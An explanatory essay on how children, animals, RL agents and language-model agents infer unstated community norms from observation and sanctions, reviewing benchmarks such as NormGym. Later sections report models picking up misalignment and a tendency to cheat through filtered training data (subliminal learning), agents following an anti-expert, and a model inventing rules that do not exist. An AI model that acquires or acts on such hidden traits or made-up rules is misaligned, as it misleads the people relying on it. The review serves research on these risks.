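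In the game, an adult had taught the children what to do, but Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested three-year-olds without any teaching. The children saw an adult do something arbitrary with an unfamiliar object once, without indicating that this was the proper way. When someone else then used the object differently, the children protested, as *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms* summarises. Schmidt and colleagues called the children promiscuous normativists for inferring a rule that nobody had indicated.

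An observer that counts diners, by contrast, would draw only a weak conclusion from one returned tray. Three-year-olds who generalise from one person will accept many false norms. This may do little harm in a family, where adults usually use objects that are new to the child in the customary way, and somebody soon corrects the child's mistakes. A robot that generalised like this would treat the first worker's way of holding a tray as a rule for the whole canteen.

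However, the children may not have inferred a norm at all. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a simpler explanation, in which the child associates the adult's action with approval or a warm feeling and dislikes it when the puppet does something unexpected. The child says "No!" or "must" only because such words have worked on other people before. On this account, protest after a single demonstration is a reason to doubt that the children inferred a norm, because one action by one person gives no evidence of what a group expects. The article proposes a test in which the puppet's "right" and "wrong" actions are equally familiar to the child. If the protest came only from surprise, it should disappear in this test.

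This objection is weaker against the game experiment, where the same movement drew more protest when it was a mistake, than against the single demonstration. Children also use brief experience in more natural settings. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) reports that children who had spent a short time in a new social environment changed how generously or helpfully they behaved to fit it. Changing one's own behaviour is different from holding others to a rule, but it is often what matters for a newcomer.

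### Why the rules are about acts

Children also have to work out whether a rule forbids an act or an outcome. "Don't litter" could mean that nobody may drop paper, or that everybody must keep the floor clear of paper. People usually infer that the rule is about the act. Nichols and colleagues explain this by the size principle, which favours the narrower of two rules that fit the examples.

Suppose a broad rule forbade both dropping paper and leaving other people's paper on the ground, and adults scolded children equally often for each. The chance that five scoldings in a row would all be for dropping paper is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If the rule covers only dropping, the chance is 100%. A child who hears five such scoldings therefore has good reason to prefer the narrow rule, because it makes them 32 times as likely. Nichols and colleagues examined records of what parents say to young children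 and found that nearly all the corrections concern something the child did.

The inference is sounder here than it was for the canteen tables that happened to hold only plates, because a scolded act is one that the rule covers. It can still be wrong, because adults notice a child who drops paper more easily than one who walks past dropped paper. An observer that learns only from reprimands will probably miss some of a community's duties to act.

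### A parrot that watched people answer questions

The closest animal parallel to watching others obey commands is a parrot watching one person respond to another's requests. The ethologist Dietmar Todt tried this with grey parrots in the 1970s. One person was the trainer, and the other was both the bird's model and its rival for the trainer's attention. The parrots learned new phrases within days but responded only to their own trainer.

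*A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication* (Pepperberg, 2021) describes how Pepperberg changed the method for a parrot called Alex. The trainer holds up something the bird likes, such as a key, and asks a second person what it is. If the answer is right, the trainer praises that person and hands over the key. If it is wrong or mumbled, the trainer scolds them and hides the key, and they try again. The two people then swap roles so that the bird sees that anyone may ask or answer, and after a few rounds the parrot gets a turn. Alex learned names for more than 100 objects, seven colours and five shapes, and could label quantities up to eight.

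To find out which parts mattered, Pepperberg's team left some of them out:

| Training | What was missing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | nothing | birds learned the words |
| Sound recordings of lessons | objects, people and any use for the word | no words learned |
| Videos of lessons | live people and a reward for the bird | no words learned |
| One live trainer | a second person using the word | no words spoken in 50 sessions |
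| Another parrot as the model | swapping of roles | words learned in about twice as many sessions |
| String of slightly altered Korean number words | objects and a use for the words | Alex recited them but never counted with them |

Griffin, the bird with the single trainer, began to use the words after only two or three sessions of the full method, whereas a new word normally takes about 20. Pepperberg concludes that he had already learned the words but didn't know what to do with them until he saw somebody else use them. Alex had the opposite problem with number words. After nine months he could say the whole string when he heard "Say number?", but he couldn't apply it to eight objects in front of him. A robot that has heard "Clear the table" many times without seeing how anyone responds would have much the same problem.

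The full method worked in every comparison, which is good evidence that it works for grey parrots. The evidence is weaker for Pepperberg's claim that every part is necessary, because most of the comparisons involved one or two birds, all in her own laboratory. She also notes that the young birds may have stopped trying to speak to a screen because earlier attempts had gone unrewarded. The method also involves more than observation, because the parrot answers questions itself and receives the object when it answers correctly.

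### Dogs that fetch and dogs that eavesdrop

McKinley and Young (2003), in *The efficacy of the model–rival method when compared with operant conditioning*, adapted the method for nine pet dogs. The dogs watched two people talk enthusiastically about an object and then had to fetch it by name from among three. They did this as quickly as after ordinary training with rewards.

Cracknell, Mills and Kaulfuss (2008), in *Can stimulus enhancement explain the apparent success of the model-rival technique*, repeated the procedure with ten dogs and compared it with simpler methods. Seven dogs passed after the full conversation. Seven also passed after one person held the toy and looked at it without saying its name, and the dogs that passed both ways learned faster without the conversation. Six passed when nobody had touched the toy in front of them. Roughly a third would have passed by luck, because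 each dog had up to ten attempts.

The test was weak because a dog could pass it by fetching the toy it had seen people handle. The people had handled only one of the three toys and always asked for that one. Some robots similarly succeeded from the scene alone. So the model/rival method has not held up as a way of teaching words to ordinary dogs.

A few unusual dogs do better. In *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels*, Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2026) studied "Gifted Word Learners", pets that already know the names of many toys. Vetmeduni's *How dogs learn by overhearing* describes the first experiment, which tested ten of these dogs. In one condition, owners named two new toys while playing with the dog. In the other, the dog only overheard its owner discussing two new toys with another person. After hearing each name for eight minutes, seven of the ten dogs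 learned the new names in both conditions. Since people had handled both new toys, a dog couldn't tell which one to fetch without using the name. Most of the dogs also succeeded when owners put the toys out of sight in a bucket before naming them.

This is good evidence that an animal can learn what a word refers to by overhearing people talk to each other. The evidence comes from a very small group of dogs, and Vetmeduni quotes the researchers as saying that most dogs do not learn this way. Kaminski, an outside expert, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "word learning" seemed slightly too strong a term. It is also unclear whether these dogs are born different or become so by being asked to fetch things.

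### "Do as I do"

Some animals can learn a command that means "copy what you just saw." In "Do as I do" training, a person performs an action the animal already knows, gives a signal such as "Do it!", and rewards the animal for doing the same. After enough examples, the person demonstrates a new action. *Multimodal imitative learning and synchrony in cetaceans* lists successes with great apes, dogs, cats, dolphins, orcas and belugas. Sasaki, Kinoshita and Konno (2025) added a sea lion in *Do as I do imitation in a steller sea lion Eumetopias jubatus*.

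*Did we find a copycat?* shows that this learning can be uneven. A cat called Ebisu practised six actions, such as spinning and opening a drawer, over 21 sessions. When her owner then slid open the lid of a container, Ebisu did the same at the first attempt. But when the owner leaned both arms on a book, Ebisu kept touching it with one paw from where she sat, and put both forelegs on it only after the owner moved it further away. She may have understood the goal as touching the book, which takes only one paw from close by.

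The method has worked in many species, though some of the evidence comes from a single animal. It shows that animals can match an action on request, including some actions they haven't practised, but because a person gives the signal every time, it doesn't show that they can work out for themselves when an action is called for. Dogs sometimes copy useless actions without being asked. *Socially priming dogs in an overimitation task* reports that some dogs touched dots on a wall after their caregiver had done so, although this achieved nothing, and that about as many did it on the fourth trial as on the first.

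### What to make of an elbow

Suppose the canteen robot sees a cook open the kitchen door with her elbow. It learns almost nothing about the rules if she is carrying a pot in both hands, because she would have used her elbow anyway, but it learns a lot if her hands are free. Say that cooks with free hands use their elbows 90% of the time if hygiene rules forbid touching the handle, and 5% of the time if they don't. Seeing her do it then multiplies the odds that there is such a rule by 18. Gergely and colleagues attributed this reasoning to infants, and it is sound for a robot whether or not infants use it.

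The cook may be using her elbow only because she has a sore wrist, so the robot should watch other cooks before it concludes that there is a rule for everyone. It also matters whether those cooks are good examples. Research on children doesn't offer a simple way to choose them. Marin and colleagues report mixed findings on whom children prefer to copy, with some studies favouring familiar people and others strangers or even non-human demonstrators. The robot can learn more from an objection. If a cook tells a visitor off for grabbing the handle, she reveals that she expects the same of others, which the robot could not learn from watching her use her own elbow.

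In the meantime the robot has to open the door somehow. If p is the probability that the rule exists, B the harm of breaking it and k the cost of copying, it should use its elbow when

p · B > k

With B = 10 and k = 1, copying is worthwhile as soon as the rule is more than 10% likely. A child who copies an adult's seemingly pointless tap on a puzzle box may therefore be acting sensibly, since tapping has no downside and the adult might know something the child doesn't. When copying has a larger downside, the same calculation favours leaving the step out, as Keupp's preschoolers often did. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) report in *Reading the Room* that language models go on copying useless behaviour even when it carries an explicit penalty.

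## How artificial newcomers learn a community's rules

An objection, such as the cook's to a visitor who grabs the door handle, rules out far more candidate rules than quiet compliance does. Suppose the robot has 50 candidates, one of which is in force, and each forbids about one move in ten. If nobody objects to a move, the robot can drop the candidates that forbid it, about a tenth of those left. If the staff object, it can drop the candidates that permit the move, about nine tenths. After two objections, less than one false candidate remains on average (49 · 0.1² ≈ 0.5). Without objections, the robot has to see 37 moves to get below one (49 · 0.9³⁷ ≈ 0.99).

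The calculation assumes that the candidates forbid unrelated moves and that somebody objects to every violation. In a busy canteen, 37 moves don't take long, so a patient observer could learn a lot without hearing any objections. But the observer can't rule out a false candidate if the moves it forbids never come up, as happened with Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer. A sanction, by contrast, marks a particular act as forbidden.

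A sanction doesn't show what was wrong with the act. If a visitor picks up a cup with his left hand at noon and sits down by the till, and the manager frowns, the offence could be the cup, the hand, the hour or the seat. Li and colleagues adopt a definition of normative competence from an agenda by Gillian Hadfield and two co-authors. Under that definition, a competent agent notices the sanction, traces it to the behaviour that caused it, and adjusts what it does and what it objects to in others. Wynn and colleagues point out that people often make the cause harder to trace by sanctioning with silence or avoidance.

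### Agents that learned to predict disapproval

Early simulations of this kind trained agents from scratch. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built a world that started with no rules, where disapproval alone determined what became a norm. Each agent has a beam that harms others. When another agent is in range, firing at it counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these occasions.

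From this record each agent trains a neural network Ψ, which estimates the probability that a member of the group would fire in context c. Training minimises

L = −(1/M) Σ [ z · log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) · log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

where M is the number of occasions and z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't. The agent also gets a bonus α for firing when Ψ(c) is at least 0.5 and a penalty β for firing when it is lower. In the main experiments β was twice α. Agents therefore learn to punish what they expect the group to punish. They also have a reason to avoid punishment, since one hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and a second hit soon afterwards costs it 10 points.

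In one of the two games, sixteen agents grow red, green and blue berries. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more of the field that colour covers, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and none prefers blue. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each would rather leave it to the others. An agent takes on the colour of the berries it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which lets the others see who has stopped planting.

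Over 20 training runs, agents with the network spread the leading colour to more than half of the field on average. They also earned more than agents without it, even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. The number of shots hardly changed, so the gain came from agents aiming at different targets. The network also helped in the other game, where a group had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

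The norm a group settled on depended partly on chance. In some runs, agents happened to plant blue berries early on and punished those who didn't work. The networks learned this pattern, and the group settled on blue, which nobody preferred.

Vinitsky and colleagues also trained agents using only the sanctions each agent had seen itself. These agents did better than those without the network but worse than those with the full record. The team had to stop training the network after 50 million steps, because otherwise the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell again. They suspect that once agents stopped doing what the group punished, the network no longer received examples of it and lost its ability to identify what to punish. The network also classified each occasion from a single image, so it could learn only norms with a visible cue, such as an agent's colour.

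### A harmless taboo and a poisonous berry

Many communities enforce rules with no practical benefit, such as what colour to wear to a funeral. Researchers call these "silly rules". *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tests whether these rules could help agents learn useful ones.

Köster and colleagues' agents collect 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, and from then on every berry is worth 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly tell which one was poisonous. A taboo can solve this problem for agents that don't understand it. Köster and colleagues give a human example, the custom in some Latin American groups of adding ash to the pot when cooking maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so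 prevents the disease pellagra, though the cooks generally say only that adding it is their tradition.

The researchers compared three conditions. The first had no taboo. In the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see. The third added a silly rule, so that eating one harmless berry also marked the agent. An agent lost 20 points for firing the punishing beam, and its target lost 35. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, so agents gained points only by punishing offenders.

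The agents first stopped hitting unmarked players, then became better at hitting marked ones, and then learned to avoid the taboo berries. With two taboos, violations and punishments were more common at first, but later fell faster and to a lower level than with one. Köster and colleagues report that agents with the silly rule were consistently better at avoiding poison.

The likely reason is that agents get more practice at punishing. An agent that eats at random breaks a taboo in about 4% of its meals when there is one taboo and in about 8% when there are two. Adding the silly rule therefore doubles the early opportunities to spot an offender, take aim and learn that punishing is rewarded. Both kinds of offender look the same, so what agents learn from punishing one also works on the other.

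However, the group's total reward was higher with the silly rule only in the middle of training. Every successful punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, and avoiding a harmless berry earns nothing. The benefit was larger in bigger groups, with more kinds of berry and with a longer delay before the poison took effect. A later article, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), also concludes that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow norms in general.

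These agents didn't have to infer what the rules were about, because the simulation decided who had broken one and marked the offender with a colour. The result is still relevant to an agent that learns by watching, since a community with many small rules gives it more enforcement to observe. For example, if canteen staff also object to hats, a robot will learn sooner what their objections look like and how serious they are.

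### Finding out which authority counts

Language models have a lot of social knowledge, but a newcomer also needs to know which rules its new community enforces. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, gave language-model agents a separate component for this. In their fruit-harvesting game, one or more institutions announce which kinds of harvesting are acceptable, and the group may follow one and ignore another. When the announcements conflict, the newcomer has to see which institution the group obeys.

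The module learns from the others' behaviour which institution they treat as authoritative. When it chooses an action, it treats any sanctions the action would bring under that institution's rules as a drawback. Agents with the module found the right institution faster than agents without it, and were better at ignoring an institution that nobody followed. The other members of the group were simple programs with fixed behaviour. The newcomer also had an easier task than the canteen robot because the institution announced its rule.

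### Fifty rules that nobody could know in advance

NormGym, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, tests newcomers on rules that nobody announces. The newcomer moves around a grid that represents a café, where five to nine other agents order, sit down and leave. It has its own errand with two goals, such as reaching the counter and then a door. A hidden norm applies to everyone, and an agent that breaks it gets a red cross for one step. The newcomer's reward is

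R = R_task − λ · ω

where ω is 1 if it has just received a cross and 0 if it hasn't. With λ = 20 and 10 points for each goal, one violation cancels the reward for the whole errand.

All 50 norms are arbitrary, so a model can't know them from its training. Twelve concern access, such as a rule that nobody may leave by the bottom door. Eleven concern procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen set the shape of the queue, such as a zigzag or a bend to the left. The other eleven allocate places, such as a rule that people in orange shirts leave on the left, those in green at the bottom and those in blue on the right.

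The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. It knows from its prompt that a norm may apply and that red crosses mark violations, and it writes down its current guess at each step. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. It then uses its last guess, unchanged, in six test episodes, three in the café and three in a place it has never seen, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues arranged these episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success means completing both goals without any violations.

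| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new places | Goals completed, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
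| Best human result per norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when it was told the rule, so most of its failures came from not having learned it. The models had different weaknesses. In the café, Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of the queueing episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 20.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better at allocation, by 48.5% to 30.3%. Scores fell only slightly in new places, which suggests that the models had mostly written down a rule rather than a route through the café.

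The human figure of 88% is a limited benchmark. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, and Li and colleagues counted only the best performance on each norm because they wanted to show that people can solve the tasks. The average participant may have done much worse.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in a different way. The researchers trained a separate network for each norm over a million steps. Without penalties, the networks completed nearly all their goals in the café but mostly broke the norm. With penalties, they waited on more than half of their steps, and the better of the two designs reached 12.7% joint success. The test also requires the newcomer to finish its errand because it could otherwise avoid breaking rules by standing still.

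### What the models ignored

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge how closely each written guess matched the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and collecting crosses. Guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after others complied.

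In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must not move within six squares of somebody from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without getting a cross. Every violation in NormGym draws a cross, so any one of these moves should have been enough to show that no such rule existed. The model dropped the rule only when it received a cross itself. Most human participants said they had learned by watching others, or equally from others and from their own violations.

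The set-up probably made the gap wider. The models received a written record of their last ten steps, which included everybody's positions but only their own sanctions. They also received a record of up to five of their own earlier sanctions. Another agent's cross appeared only in the picture, for a single step, and was not recorded in writing unless the model mentioned it in its reasoning. A newcomer with a written list of everyone's sanctions might learn more from them. The set-up doesn't fully account for the 173 moves, because the recent positions were in the record and the model could see in each picture that nobody had a cross.

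The written guesses also contained rules that didn't exist. Opus 5 often listed four or more rules, of which 43% had no basis in the norm and 29% repeated the task instructions. For one queueing norm, it correctly described how the line bends to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and no-entry areas. Following these invented rules often only makes the newcomer take a detour, so they barely affect the scores. In a hospital, a robot that stays out of areas it is supposed to enter would be at least a nuisance.

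Li and colleagues then tried to teach a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the missing ability, training it on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. Its accuracy rose from 16.6% to 47.0% at picking the norm from a list after seeing what had happened so far, from 26.0% to 55.7% at choosing a permitted and efficient move, and from 53.4% to 79.9% at judging whether another agent's move broke the norm.

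These exercises helped little in the game. The untrained model's joint success on the 17 test norms was 0%, and no single exercise raised it above 3.9%. A mixture of choosing moves and judging others raised it to 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes, but the model still hardly revised its guesses after seeing what others did. The experiment is weak evidence about what training could do for a stronger model, since this one began by failing every episode.

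### A debate that goes silent

"Reading the Room" (Wynn et al., October 2026) replaces the café with a discussion. Three language models work on difficult multiple-choice questions, and seeing each other's reasoning helps them answer. Two of them, both GPT-5 Nano, know a norm about how to write that the newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, doesn't know. If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, it gets only "No response." instead of the others' reasoning.

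The 48 norms are again arbitrary. A message may have to contain a check mark, use the word "true" exactly twice, begin with the made-up word "gramblix", or say "drendal" instead of "and". Across 50 questions, the newcomer goes from only observing to taking part more and more often.

A newcomer with nothing but a memory of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norm, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. They conclude that a newcomer needs a normative module. They tried four kinds, each of which edits the newcomer's message before it goes out:

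| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | rewrites the message to match the members' transcripts, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | describes the norm from the members' transcripts, then applies the description |
| Contrastive | compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that got no answer |
| Theory of Mind | also estimates what each member believes the norm to be |

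The modules helped a great deal, but part of their advantage may come from their prompts, which include instructions to match the members' messages or to look for a hidden norm. The newcomer's prompt has no mention of a norm, only advice to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others don't engage.

Direct Edit did best, following the norm 61% of the time on average. Results also varied with the model that ran the module, averaging 69% for Gemma 4 31B, 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. Norms that required inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase were easiest, at 61%, and those that required using a word an exact number of times were hardest, at 17%. In some of these failures, the module may have identified the rule but not carried it out, since a small model can identify that "true" must appear twice and still miscount.

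Other results are harder to explain by how difficult the rule was. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed the norm of beginning messages with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same norm with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. The Contrastive module scored zero on many norms. Its editing prompt called for plain text without special characters, which may explain some of these zeros, because about a third of the norms required a symbol or an emoji.

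### Copying habits along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, such as writing everything in lower case or scattering exclamation marks. The newcomer had enough evidence to tell these habits from the norm, because members without them still got answers, but it copied them anyway. Combinations of module and model that followed the norm better also copied more habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm.

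Direct Edit prompts the model to make the message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, which include the habits, so its copying is unsurprising. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules look for what separates accepted messages from rejected ones, yet they still copied the habits, though somewhat less. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module wrote that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". In another, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module named only "velmish".

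Adding a star to a message is an easy precaution, so the researchers also tested what happened when copying used up limited space. They limited messages to 200 words and told the newcomer and its module about the limit. They also gave the members wordy habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or working through the alphabet in alliterative sentences. A selective newcomer would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm, much as preschoolers copy fewer useless steps when copying has a downside for them.

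Both the newcomer's accuracy and its norm-following fell steeply with nearly every module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best at following norms, both fell by more than half. The drop was largest for the combinations that had copied most before, so Wynn and colleagues infer that these combinations kept copying and ran out of space. That is reasonable, but long, elaborate transcripts could also have made the norm harder to find.

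### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Li and colleagues tried a similar test and got a more encouraging result. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an extra, unenforced habit, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every step. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never named the habit as the norm. The two tests differed in several ways:

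| | NormGym | Debate community |
|---|---|---|
| Model that inferred the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | smaller models, such as Gemma 4 31B |
| Norms | eight it had already mastered | any, including ones it rarely followed |
| Who had the habit | all the other agents | individual members |
| Sanction | a cross on one agent after one move | silence after a whole message |
| What counted as failure | breaking the norm, or naming the habit as the norm | copying any habit |

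The large difference in strength between the models may not be the main reason. In the debate study, the model that followed norms best also copied a lot, so strength alone didn't prevent copying there. The choice of norms certainly favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, because a model that reliably finds a norm is less likely to be distracted from it.

The sanctions in NormGym also make it easier to tell habits from rules. A newcomer that walks without pausing and gets no cross learns that pausing is not required. In the debate, a message that follows neither the norm nor the habit gets no reply, and one that follows both gets a reply, so the newcomer can't tell which of the two mattered. It would have to leave out the habit on purpose and see whether the others still reply. Wynn and colleagues want future systems to work out whether a message would have drawn the sanction without a particular feature.

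Finally, the tests measured different things. GPT-5.6 Sol could have paused after every step and still succeeded, since pausing breaks no norm and lowers the score by only a tenth of a point. The NormGym result therefore shows that the habit rarely kept the model from following the norm, but the model may still have copied the habit. The debate study counted every copied habit, even when the newcomer also followed the norm. Running the same models in both settings, and measuring copying and stated beliefs in each, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

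GPT-5.6 Sol also made mistakes, and it did worse on the two norms that forbade a particular door. When the bottom door was forbidden, it interpreted the other agents' pauses as evidence of a norm about queueing and right of way.

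## What happens when the observed agents are bad models

In NormGym, only one agent in the café ignored the norm, and a red cross marked each of its violations. A robot might instead start work in a canteen where most of the staff have stopped washing their hands and nobody minds. If it learns by watching them, it will learn that washing is optional.

### Learning from an expert that comes and goes

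In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) trained agents to learn from a companion on the spot. Each agent moves through a simulated landscape with obstacles and several coloured spheres. It has to keep visiting the spheres in a certain order, which changes with every episode and which the agent isn't told. It earns 1 point for whichever sphere it visits first and for each correct one after that, and loses 1 point for each wrong one. The reverse order also counts as correct, so with five spheres a random guess at the order is right one time in 12. In some episodes, a scripted expert that knows the order visits the spheres too.

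The agents learned by reinforcement learning and got points only for their own visits, not for following the expert. Their networks had memory, and an extra loss trained them to predict where the expert was, which made them pay attention to it. The expert also dropped out at random moments, so an agent gained by remembering the route. Agents that trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres. Agents without memory or without the extra loss also scored zero. If the expert never dropped out in training, agents followed it but could not continue alone.

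To measure how much an agent takes from the expert and keeps, Bhoopchand and colleagues used

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score, and the A terms are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode, never appears, or leaves halfway. An agent that ignores the expert gets 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves gets ½ + ¼ = 0.75, and one that also remembers gets 1.

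The best agents kept scoring long after the expert had left, and in 1,000 trials they always went round in the direction it had shown them. The human demonstrations all came from one member of the team, so they show little about how the agents would cope with people in general. The tests also don't show whether an agent remembered the order of the spheres or just a path across the landscape.

In a small, flat world with four spheres, agents eventually stopped needing the expert. They found the order by trial and error, and CT fell towards 0 while their scores kept rising. For the harder worlds, the team used a training schedule that made the worlds more difficult as the agents improved, which kept CT between about 0.75 and 0.85. This schedule probably also kept the agents dependent on the expert. They learned to follow it because it knew something they didn't. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural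 Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the work, argues that an agent that could see everything relevant and treat each situation separately would never learn to use an expert.

### Following the wrong partner

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the same kind of agent with an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it, kept losing points, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its inputs included its latest reward, so it had the information it needed to stop. Bhoopchand and colleagues also found that, after a wrong demonstration, their agent kept repeating the wrong route even when its partner had gone.

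Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but serve the wrong goal. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the edge of the map. A stuck agent scores about 0, while one that skilfully follows an anti-expert scores far below 0.

Every partner in training was an expert, so whenever a partner was present, "go where the partner goes" earned the same points as "visit the spheres in the right order". Training therefore did not favour the intended rule. Like the brake light on the dashboard, the partner was a reliable cue during training but not in the test.

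Wrong partners in training would separate the two rules. Suppose a partner makes 20 visits in an episode. An agent that copies them all earns 20 points with an expert. With an anti-expert it earns 1 point for the first sphere and loses 19 on the others, which makes −18. A more careful agent stops copying after its first penalty and enters no more spheres, so it earns 20 with the expert and 0 with the anti-expert. If a share q of partners are anti-experts, the careful agent's average lead is

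(1 − q) · (20 − 20) + q · (0 + 18) = 18q

The lead is zero with no anti-experts and 0.9 points per episode with 5%. The mix should also include good partners who sometimes make mistakes, or the agent will learn to abandon an expert at the first one.

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a variety of partners, including some with different goals. Shah and colleagues found evidence that a little variety can be enough in another game. Agents trained with a coin always at the far right of the level learned to run right, and mostly ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. After training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, agents collected it wherever it was. This is encouraging, but a designer has to guess in advance which kind of variety matters.

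The sphere agent could check its partner against a score, but the canteen robot can only go by other people's reactions, so it will see no objections to dirty hands if nobody there minds them.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

The anti-expert's mistakes were visible, but a model can also pick up a trait from another model's output when that output has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* and call it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a number in the right format and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 examples. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than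 60% of the time afterwards.

Worse traits passed in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number sequences it generated. Its student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time to neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Students of well-behaved teachers did so less than 1% of the time. When the teacher wrote solutions to school math problems instead, and the team kept only correct solutions that looked harmless, its student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

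They also proved a theorem that explains why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. A simple case shows the idea. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J describe how the outputs for some input respond to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One step of training the student to match it, with a squared-error loss, moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

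Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears. Qureshi (2026), summarising an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers, compares the numbers to a fingerprint of the model that wrote them.

In the tests by Cloud and colleagues, different models generally did not pass traits to each other, except for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that traits can pass between models without shared starting weights. They ran thousands of tests on small models and counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student.

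| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last figure would rarely exceed about 4% by chance, so the effect between different designs is real, though small. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In the Pythia models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect.

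In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that keeping the student close to its original weights made it pick up more of the teacher's preference. They trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that loved cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all the weights freely, and 87% of the time when training was restricted to a very simple adjustment of each weight matrix.

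None of this is a reason to worry about a robot that watches people, since it shares no weights with them. Newcomers that only read what others write are probably safe too, because the effect vanished when Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences in the model's prompt instead of training on them. The risk is greatest when developers train a model on the output of a closely related one, which is common practice. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that even a tendency to cheat in agent tasks can be passed on this way, although the result depends heavily on the exact set-up.

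### One cooperative agent among five

Good conduct might also spread between agents. *Alignment Propagation* (Zheng, Hsing and colleagues) proposes training one "seed" agent to cooperate and letting it influence agents without that training. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in full. In each of the main game's ten rounds, two teams of five language models choose whether to cooperate or defect. Team members speak in turn and then vote. Both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6.

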